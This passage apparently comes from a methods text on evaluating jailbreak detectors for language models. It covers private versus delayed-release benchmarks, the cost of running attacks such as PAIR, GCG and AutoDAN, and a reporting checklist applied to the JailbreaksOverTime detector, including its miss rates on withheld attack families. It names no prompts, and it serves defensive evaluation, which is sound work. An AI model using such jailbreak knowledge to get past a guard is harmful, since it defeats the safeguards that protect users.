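Private benchmarks are harder to check. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a review that found problems in about a third of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for software agents. The review relied partly on community reports, which a private benchmark wouldn't receive. Fixing the problems changed some reported accuracies but did not fully overturn the ranking. Wohnig and colleagues add that users of a private benchmark have to trust whoever selects the items and computes the scores.

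Delayed publication recovers some of this. Before the test, the organizers can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that would change if anyone altered the item. When they release the retired items, outsiders can check them against the hashes and look for mistakes. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) combines later release with sealed tasks and a requirement to freeze each submitted model before the test. Published jailbreaks may still work on some deployed models, so the delay can't be too short.

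Adding fresh attack families takes continuing work, because someone has to find or invent each attack, make it work and write matching harmless requests. Running the attacks also takes a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues count up to 60 responses each from the attacking model, the target and the judge when PAIR is run on a single prompt. Using ten prompts per family instead of 50 saves some of this computation, which can then be used for more families.

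Having a language model write variants of known attacks is easier than collecting new attack families, but variants of one attack are more like extra prompts than new families. A team that can collect only a few families can still test its guard well on known attacks and limit its claim to those.

### What to report

The table lists what readers need in order to interpret a score, and applies the list to *JailbreaksOverTime*. Each score needs its own FRR.

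| Item | What to report | Piet and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | ASR and FRR on prompts already learned | Not stated |
| Test-then-learn | ASR and FRR over the stream | 0.3% of jailbreaks missed at an FRR of 0.1% |
| Frozen, known families | ASR and FRR on new prompts | Not stated |
| Frozen, new families | ASR and FRR on withheld families | 86% of GCG and 90% of AutoDAN attacks missed; FRR not stated |
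| Successes before adaptation | Number for each new family, and prompts needed to adapt | Not stated |
| Stream | Length, share of harmless prompts, orders and repeated runs | About 23,500 prompts, 83% harmless; one order, by date; ten runs |
| Feedback source | Who or what labels the prompts, and whether attackers can influence it | Human labels for one month, then the detector's own verdicts |
| Test accesses | Number of times anyone used the final set, and what they learned | Not stated |
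| Intervals | 95% intervals clustered by family, with the number of families | Based on variation between runs, not between exploits |
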